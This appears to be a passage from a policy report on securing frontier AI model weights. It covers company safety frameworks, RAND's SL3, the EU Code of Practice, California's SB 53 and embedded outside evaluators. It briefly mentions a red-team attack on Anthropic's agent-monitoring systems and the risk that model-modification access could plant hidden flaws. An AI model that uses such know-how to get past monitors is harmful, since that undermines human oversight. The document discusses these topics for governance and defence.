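Vague promises are common in these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices that other companies already use.

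The scores cover all kinds of risk, so they don't show how well each company protects its weights. The closest category, risk treatment, had a median score of 21 percent, but it includes safeguards against misuse as well as measures against theft. The researchers also scored what companies had written rather than what they did, so a company's score could be higher or lower than its practices deserve.

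Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Many also used phrases like "as appropriate" for important decisions. The researchers concluded that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account.

### Are the leading labs near SL3?

Some leading developers probably meet SL3 for some of the measures. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data are both typical of SL3, and Anthropic had at least early versions of both in 2025. Thiergart informally estimated that year that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of a leading lab against SL3 since then.

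A lab could fully meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard without meeting RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, and much of it consists of protection against a lab's own employees. ASL-3 excluded sophisticated insiders, which led to the dispute over cloud staff.

OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, which cover information security in general. They show that a company has working security procedures, but because of the gap that FAI found in current standards, an auditor may never ask where the weights are.

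Outsiders learn more from a direct test. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Few companies let outsiders attempt such attacks and then publish the successful ones, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic's security is worse than its competitors'. It does suggest that a list of controls, even 100 of them, is weak evidence of security until someone has tried to get past them.

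### The European rules

The EU asks for all three parts of the proposal. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to protect them adequately against cyberattack and theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains what that means in practice, and an appendix covers security. These are its main requirements for unreleased weights:

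| Step | What companies that sign agree to do |
|---|---|
| Track the copies | Keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights; monitor access and raise an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Limit the people | Authorize only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months; limit how many people have access that doesn't go through a hardened interface |
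| Harden the interfaces | Review every software interface to the weights for leaks; use methods such as limits on the rate of output |

The Code also includes background checks for people who have access to the weights or might reasonably get it.

The Code sets no limit on the number of people or on output. A company with 300 people on its list would clearly exceed the limit in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but under the Code it could argue that it had already cut the list from 500. Even so, the register goes further than what the companies promise in public, and it is the measure that would have helped most in the example of the four forgotten copies.

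OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also its public summary for the Code, and its security headings closely follow those of the appendix, but it doesn't mention a register. OpenAI may well have one, but outsiders can't tell, because the public version only has to summarize a longer document that the AI Office can read.

The Code is voluntary (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), but the duties in the Act are mandatory. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and it can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal. A company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the appendix on weights, and Meta refused to sign.

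These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The delay that EU governments approved in June 2026 covers high-risk AI systems, not these duties. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million.

A large fine deters only if somebody can find the violation. An inspector would have to search a company's systems for copies that are missing from its register, which takes skill and a lot of access. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing about AI agents, argue that governments struggle to pay for the expertise this kind of oversight requires. They also warn that leaving so much to industry could weaken the rules.

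### California and the federal government

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from being changed or moved without permission. It does not require them to keep a register, limit the number of people with access or harden the interfaces. It mostly requires companies to state their own commitments and follow them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about half a percent of what Google's Gemini Ultra cost to train.

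SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it for its own research, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under this part of the law.

The EU's Code is stricter here. Companies that sign it must report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days. The reports wouldn't automatically become public, but the AI Office would have a count of known thefts, which could eventually remove some of the guesswork from estimates of how likely people are to steal weights.

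The most specific federal guidance on storing weights seems to be *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA, other American agencies and their partners in four allied countries. It advises organizations to harden the interfaces to the weights and isolate weight storage, for example in a separate, highly restricted network zone or a hardware security module. This is close to what RAND recommends, but it is not binding, and it was written mainly for organizations that run models on their own premises. A current hardware security module could also hold the encryption key for a frontier model's weights but not run the model.

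In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the controls, the department announced that it would withdraw them.

### More outsiders in the building

Regulators ask companies to limit access, but many safety researchers want them to give more people access. Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly through an interface shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is too late, because incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face come from models that are still in development.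 Many risks also depend on a company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't see through an interface.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive details.

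OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

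Some of these restrictions make sense as protection against theft. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on site, so evaluators don't need to take sensitive material back to their own offices. Access is also temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will be at OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on what they can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

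How much risk six more people add depends on whether they can read the weights. "Employee-like" access doesn't necessarily include this, because most employees at an AI company can't read them. None of the announcements mentions raw access. If six evaluators joined an access list of 20, and each person had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the risk of a leak would rise from 2.0 to 2.6 percent. If they only used the same internal tools as ordinary staff, the list would stay at 20 and the risk from people who can copy the weights would not change.

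How long people have access matters as much as how many have it. Six people with access for four months amount to two person-years. At a risk of 0.1 percent per person per year, that would add only about 0.2 percentage points, even if all six had raw access. Giving six people permanent access would add about 3 points over five years.

### Which outside access raises the risk of theft?

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defense institute RUSI, rates the risks of different kinds of access. The researchers held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. A high rating means that theft would be much harder without that kind of access, not that theft is likely.

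| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see the answers | Medium | Low |
| Read the model's internals, including weights | High | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | None listed |
| See system settings | None listed | None listed |
| See training data and methods | None listed | High |
| See evaluation data and results | None listed | Medium |
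| Use connected tools and networks | None listed | None listed |
| Reach the chips and servers | Medium | Low |

The only high rating for theft is for reading a model's internals. That category is too broad to be much use for designing access, because it includes both weights and activations. Somebody who can open the weight file can copy the model in minutes, whereas an evaluator who studies activations on the server and takes out a chart is using the kind of interface that RAND recommends. A company could let an evaluator study activations this way while refusing access to the weight file.

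The medium rating for asking questions refers mainly to distillation, which any paying customer can attempt. An evaluator poses a greater risk than a customer only if they can see things the customer can't, such as the model's raw written reasoning or the scores behind each token.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. For theft, it is less serious than read access. An evaluator who sends in training data never receives any weights if the tuned model stays on the server, as in RAND's reviewed functions.

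Exposing training data and methods, by contrast, has no direct link to theft but creates a high risk that somebody could rebuild the model. That risk is probably the larger danger from embedded evaluators, who can talk to staff and read internal documents. Anthropic seems to agree. It removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

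Attackers can also steal an evaluator's access. Hurel and colleagues name phishing and compromised insiders as ways to get an evaluator's login details. If the evaluator has only an API key, a code that lets a program use the model, a thief can query the model but not download it. The risk of theft and the Llama leak, which began with copies for researchers, are both good reasons to give outsiders keys instead of copies.

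Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar protections. They want outsiders to work in environments from which they can't export the weights, with background checks, recorded sessions and permissions that expire automatically. They also want evaluators to pass a security check before they get access, which could be hard for a small nonprofit.

Companies that sign the EU's Code agree to limit who can reach the weights, but also to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define how much is sufficient. A company that wants to keep evaluators out can cite security, though that excuse is much weaker if the company has good interfaces for them to use.

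An evaluator could check how well a company protects its weights without any of the high-risk access. The evaluator could compare the register of copies with what is on the servers, count the people and agents who can read the weights, and try to get a harmless dummy file past the output limit, all without opening the real weights file. No lab has announced that it will let an outsider count its copies. The OpenAI pilots cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and METR's work at Anthropic covers the risks from Anthropic's models.
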